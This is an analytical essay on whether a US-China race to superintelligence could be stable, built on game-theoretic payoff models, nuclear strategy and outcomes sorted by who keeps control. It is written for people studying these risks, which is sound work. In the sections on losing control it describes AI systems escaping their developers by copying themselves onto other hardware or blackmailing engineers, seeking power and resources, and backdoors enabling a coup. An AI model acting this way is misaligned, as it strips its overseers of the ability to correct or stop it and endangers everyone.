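# The stability of a US-China race to superintelligence

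## The race, control and three meanings of stability

A race to superintelligence is a competition to be first to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that greatly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. The competition counts as a race when competitors put speed ahead of safety for fear that somebody else will finish first. The main competitors are in the United States and China. No one has built ASI yet. Many writers expect it to follow, perhaps quickly, from artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can substitute for people on most or all cognitive tasks, and several models of the race stop at AGI. Game theorists, nuclear strategists and AI researchers have all asked whether the competition could settle down or would destroy both countries, but they do not always mean the same thing by "control" or "stable".

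### Who is racing, and for what

Companies do most of the AI development. Sergey Brin pushed Google's AI team to work 60-hour weeks because he thought winning the AGI race required it (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*). In China, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap toward superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, used that announcement to argue that an American pause would hand China the advantage (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*).

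Governments support the companies. Successive American administrations have used export controls and investment restrictions to keep key technology from rivals, and China has industrial policies of its own. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, went further and recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Most models nevertheless have just two players, both states. Abraham and colleagues assume that a country can always speed up its companies by moving resources away from risk mitigation. Roussel and colleagues justify using two players on the grounds that few places have the computing power and talent. Both simplifications are reasonable, but they leave out a step, because a government that wants restraint must first restrain its own companies.

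First place is usually thought to matter because of a possible "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which build better ones again, until a small lead becomes overwhelming. Some writers think the first state to get there could dominate the world, but others doubt it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports the objections that brilliant ideas must still go through procurement and production, and that espionage might make any lead short-lived. If the doubters are right, second place is tolerable and much of the pressure to race goes away.

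It is also unclear whether both countries are racing. Rendall and colleagues see little evidence in China's public conduct that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports. They add that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is.

### Keeping control and losing it

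A developer controls a system if it can reliably direct the system, correct it and stop it. Loss of control means the system acts outside its developer's direction and nobody can correct or stop it. Control in this sense does not guarantee anyone else's safety, because a developer could use a perfectly controlled superintelligence for conquest.

Published definitions of loss of control differ mainly over whether people could regain it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which leaves room for recovery. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. *Degrees,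 Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) found no common definition and proposed three degrees instead. A "deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage and can be contained only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. A "strict" loss of control is permanent and causes the most severe harm possible, such as human extinction.

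The stability of a race depends greatly on how severe a loss of control would be. Roussel and colleagues model the severe case, in which an uncontrolled ASI can do a state more harm than winning could ever do it good. Abraham and colleagues raise the possibility that minor accidents from hasty development would instead provoke a public backlash and slow everyone down.

People can lose control of AI even if no system acts against them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes humans passively ceding control from AI systems actively undermining it, and adds that someone might release a highly autonomous system on purpose. According to the paper, today's systems have used limited abilities to undermine control in certain scenarios. This is evidence about components of the danger, but it does not establish that current systems could cause a full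 loss of control. Experts disagree widely about how likely future systems are to cause one. There is less dispute that racing raises the odds. Rendall and colleagues argue that it shortens the time available for alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its designers intend) and draws money and people away from it.

### A game with two players and two choices

Suppose the United States and China each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race or to pause. "Pause" here means restraint that puts safety first. Each cell of the table gives the US payoff, then China's, and higher is better. The numbers are illustrative, but they fit the structure of the model by Abraham and colleagues, who call racing "accelerated" and pausing "baseline".

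| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States pauses | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| United States races | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If China pauses, the United States gets 6 by pausing and 7 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 3 by pausing and 5 by racing. Racing is therefore a dominant strategy for the United States, meaning it is the best choice whatever China does. China faces the same payoffs, so both race and each gets 5.

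That pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium because neither country gains by changing its own choice alone. A country that switched to pausing would drop from 5 to 3. Yet both would prefer the top left cell, where each gets 6. This game is a prisoner's dilemma. Even if the two countries agree that mutual restraint would be better, neither has a reason to hold back when they decide separately.

The table already subtracts 1 from both countries' payoffs whenever at least one of them races, because an uncontrolled system threatens everybody. If racing is more dangerous and the table subtracts 3 instead, mutual restraint still gives each country 6. A country that races alone now gets 5 and leaves the other with 1, and if both race, each gets 3. The best reply to a pause is now a pause, since 6 beats 5, but the best reply to a race is still a race, since 3 beats 1. The prisoner's dilemma has become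 a coordination game with two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing. Other authors call it a stag hunt or a trust dilemma, because what each country should do depends on what it expects of the other.

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) distinguishes two incentives to race, "greed" and "fear". Greed is what a player gains by racing instead of pausing when its rival pauses. Fear is what a player loses by pausing instead of racing when its rival races. In the table, greed is 1 and fear is 2. Raising the cost lowers greed to minus 1 but leaves fear at 2. The added danger therefore removes the incentive to exploit a rival that pauses, but a player still loses just as much by pausing while its rival races.

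This result depends on the model's assumption that one racing country creates the full shared danger, so a second racer adds none. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two racers were more dangerous than one. Fear would then shrink as well, and if the difference were large enough, a country might do best to pause even while its rival raced.

### Three things "stable" can mean

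In game theory, a stable outcome is an equilibrium, a set of choices that no player would want to change alone, given what the others choose. Calling an outcome stable does not mean that it will happen or that it is good. Roussel and colleagues illustrate this with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather be together than go alone to their favourite. Meeting at either shop is stable, so stability alone does not determine which one they will choose.

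An equilibrium also does not have to be survivable, so a race can be both stable and mutually destructive. The payoff of 5 for mutual racing is an average over good and bad endings. It could stand for a race with a nine in ten chance of leaving each country with 6 and a one in ten chance of a disaster that leaves each with minus 4. Each government may know this and still find that it cannot do better by stopping alone. Roussel and colleagues use "Preemption" for cases where a mutual race is the only stable outcome, and they stress that this can hold even when both states acknowledge that the race will probably end in ruin.

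In the simple model, racing remains an equilibrium even when disaster is certain. With a shared loss of 10, mutual racing gives each country minus 4, while a country that pauses alone gets minus 6. This result is partly an artefact, because the model lets the country that finishes first keep its prize even when catastrophe follows, and it is hard to see what the prize would be worth after human extinction.

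Nuclear strategists define stability differently. Kurita's *Revisiting Strategic Stability* gives their usual definition, which has two parts. Crisis stability means that neither side has an incentive to launch a nuclear first strike in a crisis, and arms race stability means that neither has an incentive to expand its nuclear arms. For AI, crisis stability would mean that neither country has reason to strike first, even under tension, and arms race stability would mean that neither has reason to speed up its programme.

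In *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, Acton (2013) argues that crisis stability and arms race stability are one phenomenon on different timescales. A state that fears a nuclear attack can fire within minutes, put its forces on alert within hours or days, move existing weapons within months, or build new ones over years. In early 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the Americans had examined a plan for a first strike the previous summer. His alarm contributed both to a long build-up of Soviet forces and to the decision to send missiles to Cuba, which led to the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War. Acton counts only changes that a state makes because it fears its adversary will use nuclear weapons first. His terms apply more loosely to AI, since a government may speed up its AI programme for profit or prestige.

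An outcome can be stable in one of the three senses and unstable in another. When mutual racing is an equilibrium, arms race stability has failed, because each country has reason to go fast. The table has no move for attacking, so it doesn't cover crisis stability. A race could be crisis-stable if neither side could gain by striking the other. A build-up can even make a first strike less tempting. Acton observes, for example, that every nuclear-armed state has mobile missiles or missile submarines, presumably in large part because they are hard to destroy. A pause that is an equilibrium in theory could still be fragile in a crisis if one government suspected the other of secretly preparing to break out of it.

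### The security dilemma, and where the nuclear comparison fails

Countries that want only safety can still end up racing. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) defined the security dilemma as the problem that many of the ways a state tries to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could raid any coast and cut off any rival's colonies, whatever the British intended. Germany built a fleet in response, which Britain saw as a threat. Advanced AI fits this pattern well, because a research programme that one government regards as a precaution looks to others much like a bid for dominance. Rendall and colleagues also point out that AI capabilities, unlike planes or missiles, are hard to count.

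Jervis thought that the main driver of the security dilemma was the harm a state would suffer if it cooperated while the other side cheated. If the state could bear that harm, it could let the other side move first and still respond in time. Americans disagreed about how severe the harm would be when they argued over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme believed that the United States had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates expected such a lead to be catastrophic.

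Nuclear deterrence eventually made waiting fairly safe. Once each superpower had forces that could survive an attack and strike back, neither had to fire on the first ambiguous warning. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* traces this idea of stability through mutual vulnerability to the economist Thomas Schelling and links it to the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The safety was never complete, since an accidental launch could kill people in the other country. But an accident inside a weapons laboratory mostly endangered the country that ran it.

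A country that waits in a race to superintelligence faces two dangers. One is that its rival succeeds and keeps control of what it builds. How bad that is depends partly on whether nuclear deterrence would still protect the loser, and the experts in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) disagree about whether AGI would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance. The other danger is that the rival succeeds and loses control. Surviving missiles don't help in that case, because deterrence works by making a government afraid to take a decision, and losing control would be an accident. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* quotes the proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a scheme for deterring bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, as saying that a rival's powerful AI threatens survival whether or not the rival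 keeps control of it.

Racing protects a country from its rival's accident only if it produces a controlled system early enough to prevent that accident, and meanwhile it creates another programme in which control can fail. The risk of a rival's accident is therefore not enough reason on its own to race. The shared danger also gives each government a direct interest in the competence of its rival's safety engineers, which it rarely had in the nuclear competition.

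*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) treats these as interdependent problems: people need arrangements that let them keep meaningful agency alongside AI, and the competing powers must stay stable enough for anyone to build those arrangements. A judgement about the race has to cover both. It is easier to start with the possible outcomes, sorted by who keeps control, and then consider the value each government puts on them, because the equilibrium depends on those values. Real rivals are unequal and choose repeatedly, unlike those in the table, so the gap in capability and the passage of time come next, followed by sabotage and preventive attack, which the table leaves out. Current evidence is most useful after that, once it is clear which quantities the answer is sensitive to. Remedies come last because they can work only by changing at least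 one of those quantities or what each government believes about them.

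## Listing the outcomes by who keeps control

Suppose the United States and China each build a superintelligence. Each government either keeps or loses control of its system, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | China keeps control | China loses control |
|---|---|---|
| United States keeps control | Two rivals have powerful systems that obey them. They may settle, threaten each other or fight. A war would cost both of them dearly. | The US system faces an escaped Chinese one. China suffers first, and everyone else follows if containment fails. |
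| United States loses control | The Chinese system faces an escaped US one. The United States suffers first, and everyone else follows if containment fails. | Two escaped systems, and no government able to stop either. Everyone bears the cost. |

Experts disagree about which of these endings to expect. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2026) sorts their views into three doctrines. Under the "dominance" doctrine, whoever builds ASI first gains an overwhelming military and economic advantage. Under the "extinction" doctrine, people lose control of ASI and then die out or lose power permanently. These two camps largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, and differ mainly over whether anyone will learn to control it in time. Under the "replacement" doctrine, AI takes over many human tasks without conquering or killing anybody,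 so none of the four endings would be very dramatic.

### Both countries keep control

If each government controls its AI, the systems do what the governments want, and the governments may want to defeat each other. Rendall and colleagues describe several ways in which obedient AI could still lead to war. Military AI gives leaders less time to decide in a crisis, which makes it tempting to let machines decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating that decision, and the idea might appeal most to a weaker state that was losing ground. Governments could also misjudge who was stronger. If a secret cyberattack had already crippled one side's forces without its knowledge, both sides might enter a confrontation expecting to win.

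A lot depends on whether nuclear deterrence would still work. Some analysts fear that ASI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon replies, as Rendall and colleagues report, that countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even an ASI would struggle to overcome them. If he is right and each country controls its own ASI, the countries would remain about as vulnerable to each other as they are now. Even so, a mistaken fear of a first strike could make a government quick to attack. Contributors to the Perry World House volume also debate whether AGI would mainly spread destructive power more widely, in which case an understanding between Washington and Beijing would not be enough.

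This ending could also go well. Rendall and colleagues note that AGI might help monitor arms control agreements and let countries make binding promises that they cannot make today. Rapid economic growth could also leave countries with less to fight over.

The two countries may never get this far, because the one that finishes first may stop the other. Under the dominance doctrine, as Amadori and colleagues describe it, a country that gained an overwhelming lead from an intelligence explosion could use threats or force to shut down every other AI programme. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which opposes the strategy, treats such an advantage as the likely aim of any nation that races to superintelligence. The country that was behind would have strong reason to act before then, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that China would not simply wait for an American victory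 or accident.

Two controlled systems are more likely to coexist if AI improves gradually, because a country that is slightly behind can then keep up. But gradual progress also makes being first less valuable, so the conditions that make this outcome more likely also give the countries less reason to race.

### China loses control and the United States does not

Amadori and colleagues describe several ways a system could escape its developers' control. It could copy itself onto other hardware or blackmail its engineers. More slowly, a society could come to depend on it so heavily that nobody dares to switch it off. If this happened in China, the Chinese government would be the first to lose its authority and infrastructure. Other countries would be exposed too, because the system could spread beyond Chinese computers.

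Whether a controlled American system could contain the Chinese one would depend mainly on which was stronger and which came first. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that a decisive advantage has to hold against other advanced AI systems as well as against armies. An American system with that kind of advantage could contain the Chinese one more or less by definition, but a government with such a system would probably have stopped the Chinese project already. The two systems are more likely to come into conflict if they are closely matched, and then nobody can be confident about the result.

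There are reasons to be pessimistic if the American system and the escaped one are evenly matched. Rendall and colleagues report a worry that AI favours attackers, for instance by helping them invent biological weapons. The American system would also have to keep people alive, which the escaped one might not try to do. The computers to shut down would be in China, a nuclear-armed country whose government might not have noticed that it had lost control, or might refuse to admit it. Chinese leaders could easily mistake an operation against a runaway data centre for an attack on their country. Containment would be much easier with their help.

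The United States could also lose control of its own AI while fighting an escaped system. Amadori and colleagues expect military competition to push governments to hand decisions to AI because they fear falling behind a less hesitant opponent. An escaped system would be the least hesitant opponent, since it would not need anyone's approval to act.

### The United States loses control and China does not

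The same mechanisms apply if an American system escapes, but an accident in the leading country is generally harder to contain than one in the country behind. Katzke and Futerman think that the United States and its allies are the best placed to develop ASI. If so, an escaped American system would probably be stronger than a Chinese one and would start with more computing power. China would have to contain it with a weaker or unfinished system.

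Washington's view of a successful containment would also depend on which country's system achieved it. If an American system contained a Chinese accident, the United States would survive as the only country with a controlled superintelligence. If a Chinese system contained an American accident, China would be the only such country, and Americans would owe their survival to a rival. Many American officials would regard this as another way of losing the race, although it is far better than extinction.

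### Both countries lose control

Two escaped systems might fight each other, divide the world between them or cooperate, and there is little basis for predicting which. None of these outcomes would give people back control. Amadori and colleagues give the usual argument for expecting the worst, which is that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy and computing power, so a system with no concern for people would eventually take resources that people need to live. Rendall and colleagues add that a state might race to reach the top of a new international hierarchy, but the escaped ASI would take that position instead. Countries that never joined the race would suffer as much as the two that did.

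### Tegmark's suicide race

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who works on AI safety, thinks a race would almost certainly end in a loss of control. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he attacked a strategy that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had called the "entente". Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would develop AI quickly, restrict its adversaries' access to chips and achieve military superiority. The coalition would then share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it.

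Tegmark called this a suicide race. Winning an ordinary arms race leaves a country better placed than its rival, but he argued that in this one both countries would suffer enormous losses as soon as either finished. He claimed that a Western race virtually guarantees a Chinese one, and that both sides would then cut corners on safety. His argument depends on the premise that people are closer to building AGI (his term, rather than ASI) than to knowing how to control it. If the premise is true, whoever finishes first will release something that nobody can control.

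Tegmark supported the premise by noting that forecasts of when AGI would arrive had moved much closer, while control had proved harder than many researchers expected. Much of what companies called alignment trained language models not to say harmful things, which is different from ensuring they don't pursue harmful goals. He also expected the first AGI to combine language models with memory, software tools and other programs, and thought research on controlling such combinations had barely begun. He repeated the warning a month later in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, after the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan Project.

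If Tegmark is right, each country has a reason to stop even without a treaty. Finishing first would be as bad for it as letting its rival finish first, so it would gain nothing by racing, even if the rival raced. He therefore expected each government, once it understood the danger, to ban uncontrollable AGI at home for its own sake. Both could keep developing "tool AI", his name for AI that people can control and use for specific purposes. They would then both want other countries to adopt the same rules.

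Several commenters on *The Hopium Wars* doubted its crucial premise. One thought that decent plans for aligning AGI already existed, so that it was "not clearly a suicide race". Others pointed out that racing could be rational even if the danger was large, because some leaders would accept a chance of uncontrolled AGI rather than let the other side take over. According to one commenter, the best choice depends on how likely an AI takeover is, how bad it would be for a rival to get controllable AGI first, and whether the rival would hold back if you did. An American government that was sure China would race anyway might do best to race even if an AI takeover was very likely.

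Suppose, for illustration, that whoever finishes first has an 80% chance of losing control, and that China will certainly continue whatever the United States does. If the United States stays out, it faces an 80% chance of catastrophe and a 20% chance of Chinese dominance. If it joins and has an even chance of finishing first, the chance of catastrophe is still 80%, but the remaining 20% is split equally between American and Chinese dominance. Joining is better for the United States as long as it does not make catastrophe more likely. If competition raised the chance of catastrophe to 90%, the choice would depend on how much worse catastrophe was than Chinese rule.

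Another commenter described developers who would race to build AGI even if they had no hope of using it safely. They might believe they could study it in a secure laboratory and learn how much to worry about a rival's version. Warnings would make them spend more on the race, unless someone convinced them that the system would escape even from the laboratory.

Tegmark argued that even people who fear permanent authoritarian rule more than extinction should prefer tool AI, with nuclear deterrence preventing either side from conquering the other. This is persuasive if both countries stop at tool AI. A critic objected that either government could impose safety standards on consumer products while secretly building AGI for its armed forces. Self-interest would then restrain a government only if it already believed that AGI was very likely to be uncontrollable, which is what the two sides disagree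 about.

Tegmark's conclusion follows if the chance of keeping control is close to zero. He gives reasons to think the chance is low, but not a way to measure it. As the chance rises, who wins starts to matter, and each government again has a reason to race.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman try to show that racing is self-defeating without estimating how likely a loss of control is. They accept the assumptions behind the usual argument that the US should race and ask what else follows from them.

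The case for racing assumes that ASI would give a decisive military advantage to the first state that built it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes this claim in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), and compares the advantage to that of nuclear weapons. ASI would have to produce a sudden leap in military power, since other states could match a gradual improvement, and it would have to defeat nuclear deterrence. The case for racing also assumes that states are rational, care above all about their own survival and understand what ASI could do. A state that did not understand ASI would have no reason to race for it.

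A country that raced under these assumptions would face three barriers in succession. The first is the risk of a great-power war, because its rivals would see the project as a threat to their existence and might attack before it was complete. Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons a rival might hold back. It might not understand ASI, but then it would not be racing. It might not know how far the project had progressed, but a project this large would be hard to hide. Or it might expect to win, but only in a race so close that neither side had time to spare for safety.

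Even if the technical work succeeds and humans keep control of ASI, the concentration of power is still a danger. If ASI can overpower foreign armies, the few people who control it can overpower everyone else in their own country. Amadori and colleagues call this a "snap coup" and note that one engineer or one cyberattack could insert a backdoor into the system. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a shorter version of Katzke and Futerman's argument, argues that the traditional constraints on executive power would become "merely advisory". A race makes this worse because it calls for speed and secrecy, which leave less of the time and openness that democratic oversight needs. "The United States keeps control" could therefore mean that a president, a company or a small faction keeps control, and the difference should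 matter a great deal to Americans who want to win the race in order to protect democracy.

They argue that the military power that makes ASI worth racing for also makes losing control of it fatal. If ASI could defeat any army on earth, it could defeat the army of a state that lost control of it. They add that racing for a decisive advantage makes an accident more likely, because a sudden leap in capability would leave little time to adapt control methods that worked on weaker systems.

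The claim about severity is mostly right, but it doesn't strictly follow from the assumed advantage, which belongs to a state that uses ASI with its own factories, power stations and armed forces. A system that could win a war with a superpower's help might not be able to defeat that superpower. This difference would disappear if the armed forces gave the system direct command of weapons and industry, and Katzke and Futerman do expect a militarily decisive ASI to act autonomously. Control might also fail during development, before the system was strong enough to beat anybody, and that failure could serve as a warning. An escaped system is also only dangerous if it does something harmful, and on this point Katzke and Futerman rely on the argument that a capable agent would seek power as a means to many different goals.

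The claim about likelihood is weaker. Katzke and Futerman show at most that losing control is more likely if ASI brings a decisive advantage than if it does not, which would be true even if the probability rose only from 1% to 3%. Their conclusion that the probability is high needs separate evidence. They also have to rule out a slower route to dominance, in which one country gradually pulls away. They think this is unlikely because states falling behind would see it coming and intervene, and because gradual improvements spread across borders. Both points are plausible, though governments use export controls and secrecy to stop that spread.

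Aschenbrenner accepts that racing is dangerous, but he thinks the danger is greatest when the race is close, so each month of American lead gives more time for safety. Katzke and Futerman reasonably reply that a comfortable lead would itself tempt a rival to attack. The leader may therefore have to choose between provoking its rival and hurrying through safety work.

Racing can still be rational under Katzke and Futerman's assumptions, as their own example shows. Suppose the United States is about to build ASI and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build ASI, leading to either a loss of control or Chinese military dominance. The example treats these outcomes as equally bad, so the United States builds ASI because 10% is less than 20%. Katzke and Futerman respond that both countries would prefer that neither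 built it. This supports an agreement between them, but doesn't show that a country should hold back alone.

The example also assumes that an American ASI would remove the danger from China. It would presumably prevent Chinese dominance, but it would not by itself prevent a Chinese accident. If the 20% were entirely accident risk, and the United States could do nothing to reduce it, building would raise the total risk from 20% to 28% (1 − 0.9 × 0.8). The United States would have to cut the Chinese risk to about 11% to keep the total at 20%. So the case for racing depends heavily on how much the winner can reduce the risk from the other project.

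### One system against two

Suppose each country has a 15% chance of losing control of its system, and the two failures are independent. Both countries keep control in 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of cases. Exactly one loses control in 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 25.5% of cases, and both do in 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25%. The chance that at least one country loses control is therefore 27.75%, compared with 15% if only one country builds a system. A third builder with the same independent risk would raise it to 38.6%.

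The table repeats the calculation for a 30% risk, and for fully correlated failures, where either both countries lose control or neither does. Expert estimates of the real risk differ widely, so all these numbers are illustrative.

| | 15% each, independent | 15% each, fully correlated | 30% each, independent | 30% each, fully correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep control | 72.25% | 85% | 49% | 70% |
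| Exactly one loses control | 25.5% | 0% | 42% | 0% |
| Both lose control | 2.25% | 15% | 9% | 30% |
| At least one loses control | 27.75% | 15% | 51% | 30% |
| Loss of control if only one country builds | 15% | 15% | 30% | 30% |

If the US and China each have an independent 30% risk of losing control of their systems, the chance that at least one loses control is 51%. If the risks are fully correlated, that chance falls to 30%, but any loss of control happens in both countries and leaves no controlled system to help.

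Real failures would probably fall somewhere in between. Developers who use similar methods may make the same mistakes, and a race puts both under the same pressure to hurry. Theft would link the systems more closely. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, a fictional scenario, China steals the weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) of a leading American model and adapts them. Both countries' systems would then share any hidden flaw in the original. But an early accident in one country might frighten the other into stopping, which would make a double failure less likely.

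All these figures assume that both countries finish. If the first to finish keeps control and immediately stops the other project, the chance of an escaped system falls back to 15%, since only one country ever has a system that could escape. This is the best argument for wanting a clear winner, but stopping the other project might take a war.

If both finish, the total danger depends on *c*, the chance that a controlled system contains an escaped one. If each system has an independent 15% risk of escaping, the chance of an uncontained escape is 2.25% + 25.5% × (1 − *c*). This is 27.75% if containment never works. If containment always works, it is 2.25%, far below the 15% risk from a single system.

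If the two countries are equally likely to lose control, a second system reduces the danger only when the chance of containment, *c*, is above one half. The second system does harm when it escapes and the first fails to contain it, and it helps when the first escapes and the second contains it. The two systems are equally likely to escape, so harm and help balance when containment works half the time. The threshold is the same if the risk of losing control is 30%, or if the two countries' losses of control are partly correlated. Nobody has evidence from which to estimate *c*, but the obstacles to containment make one half look optimistic, especially when the stronger system escapes.

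This comparison also understates the danger of racing, because it gives each racer the same 15% risk as a country that builds alone and takes its time. If rushing doubles each racer's risk to 30%, containment has to work about six times in seven to bring the overall risk back down to 15%.

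## Valuing the outcomes and finding the equilibrium

Two governments could agree on the odds of every outcome and still choose differently because they value the outcomes differently. Finding the equilibrium therefore requires putting a number on how much each government values each outcome. Abraham and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, need only four numbers to describe the race to AGI.

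### The RAND model

In the model, exactly one country develops AGI. That country gets a payoff *A*, which covers the economic, military and diplomatic benefits of being first. The other country gets *B*, the benefit of adopting AGI that another country developed. The difference, *A* − *B*, is the winner's advantage.

Each country again chooses between "baseline" and "accelerated" development. Someone develops AGI even if both choose baseline. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of finishing first. If only one accelerates, the other finishes first with probability *x*, which lies between 0 and 0.5. The lower *x* is, the more accelerating raises a country's chance of finishing first.

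If either country accelerates, both lose an amount, *c*, which covers harm from the use of AGI to make new weapons, conflict between great powers and loss of control. Like the payoffs, *c* is an average, so a 10% chance of a disaster in which each country loses 30 gives a *c* of 3, as does a 30% chance of one in which each loses 10.

The table gives the US payoff for each pair of choices, averaged over who finishes first. China's payoffs mirror these.

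| | China: baseline | China: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| United States: baseline | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| United States: accelerated | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* |

If China chooses baseline, accelerating changes the US payoff by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*. The first term is the value of speed. Accelerating raises the US chance of finishing first by 0.5 − *x*, and finishing first is worth *A* − *B* more than finishing second. The United States gains by accelerating if the value of speed exceeds *c*.

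Now suppose China accelerates. The United States loses *c* whether or not it accelerates, so *c* cancels and the gain from accelerating is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). This is positive whenever finishing first is better than finishing second, so the United States accelerates too.

The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. In that case, both countries accelerate, their chances of winning stay at 50%, and each loses *c* and gains nothing. If (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is less than *c*, the game is a coordination game.

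For illustration, let *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.3. The value of speed is then 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. The next table gives the US payoffs for three values of *c*.

| | *c* = 1 | *c* = 3 | *c* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose baseline | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 | −4 |
| The United States accelerates alone | 6.6 | 4.6 | −2.4 |
| China accelerates alone | 3.4 | 1.4 | −5.6 |
| US gain from accelerating if China chooses baseline | 0.6 | −1.4 | −8.4 |
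| US gain from accelerating if China accelerates | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

As in the simpler game earlier, a small shared cost gives a prisoner's dilemma and a larger one gives a coordination game. The last row is the same in every column, so accelerating remains the best reply to acceleration no matter how large *c* becomes.

The value of speed matters as much as the danger. If careful development barely slowed a country down, so that *x* was 0.45, the value of speed would fall from 1.6 to 0.4, and even a *c* of 1 would allow mutual restraint. The same would happen if *x* stayed at 0.3 but second place was worth 8 instead of 2. Abraham and colleagues also mention a possible second-mover advantage, where the country behind benefits from the leader's work. If *B* were greater than *A*, neither country would want to accelerate, even if its rival did.

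### Whose system causes the damage

The result that a country should always race against a racing rival rests on a questionable assumption. In Abraham and colleagues' payoffs, both countries bear the full loss *c* once either accelerates, even if the careful country finishes first. But they also distinguish the riskier AGI that accelerated development produces from the safer one that baseline development produces, and one would expect the loss to depend on which arrives.

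Suppose instead that the countries lose *c* only if a country that accelerated finishes first. A country that stays at baseline then makes that loss less likely, because it has a 30% chance of finishing first with the safer system. The US gain from accelerating against an accelerating China falls from 1.6 to 1.6 − 0.3*c*, which is negative once *c* is above about 5.3. At *c* = 6, for example, the United States gets 0.2 by staying at baseline and 0 by accelerating. Staying at baseline is then its best choice whatever China does, so mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium.

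Which version is more realistic depends on the source of the danger. The original assumption fits dangers such as an accident that a rushed project could have before anyone finishes, or a war that the race could start regardless of who would have won. The alternative better fits the danger of a finished system escaping its developers, but only if a careful winner could prevent the reckless project from finishing later. Neither version describes a country that stops work altogether, because it has no chance of finishing first.

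### How much trust restraint requires

The model can also be used to calculate how much trust a country needs before it should hold back. Let *t* be Washington's estimate of the chance that China will hold back. Under the original assumption about *c*, accelerating in the example gains the United States 1.6 − *c* if China holds back and 1.6 if China accelerates, for an average gain of 1.6 − *tc*. The United States should therefore hold back if *t* × *c* is greater than 1.6, the value of speed.

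When *c* is 1, no amount of confidence that China will hold back is enough for the United States to hold back itself. The United States needs to be at least 53% confident when *c* is 3, and only 16% when *c* is 10. A greater shared danger thus lowers the trust that restraint requires, but the race can still happen if trust is missing. If the United States is certain that China will accelerate, *t* is zero and *c* makes no difference.

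### Tan's suicide region

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), the finance scholar David Tan argues that the size of a shared catastrophe does nothing to slow a race to AGI. Tan starts from the theory of "real options", which treats an investment opportunity as something the investor can use now or keep for later. The theory usually favours waiting when a mistake would be costly and irreversible. Tan tries to explain why the United States and China appear to be speeding up instead.

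His model begins near the end of the race, when a country has to decide whether to deploy. The first country to deploy is the leader and the other is the follower. The leader pays a cost *I*. With probability π the AGI is aligned and produces a value *V*, of which the follower receives a share *S*. Otherwise it is misaligned, and each country suffers a loss *D*. The expected payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

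Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The payoffs from leading and following both include the expected loss from ruin, (1 − π)*D*. Subtracting the follower's payoff from the leader's cancels this term and leaves (1 − 2*S*)π*V* − *I*. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect". Leading is better than following once *V* exceeds the preemption threshold, *I* / [(1 − 2*S*)π], which does not depend on *D*.

The leader might still expect to lose by deploying. It breaks even only when *V* reaches the survival threshold, [*I* + (1 − π)*D*] / [(1 − *S*)π], which does depend on *D*. Tan calls the range between the thresholds the "suicide region". In that range, a country would rather deploy than let its rival deploy, although it expects deployment to leave it worse off than if AGI had never arrived.

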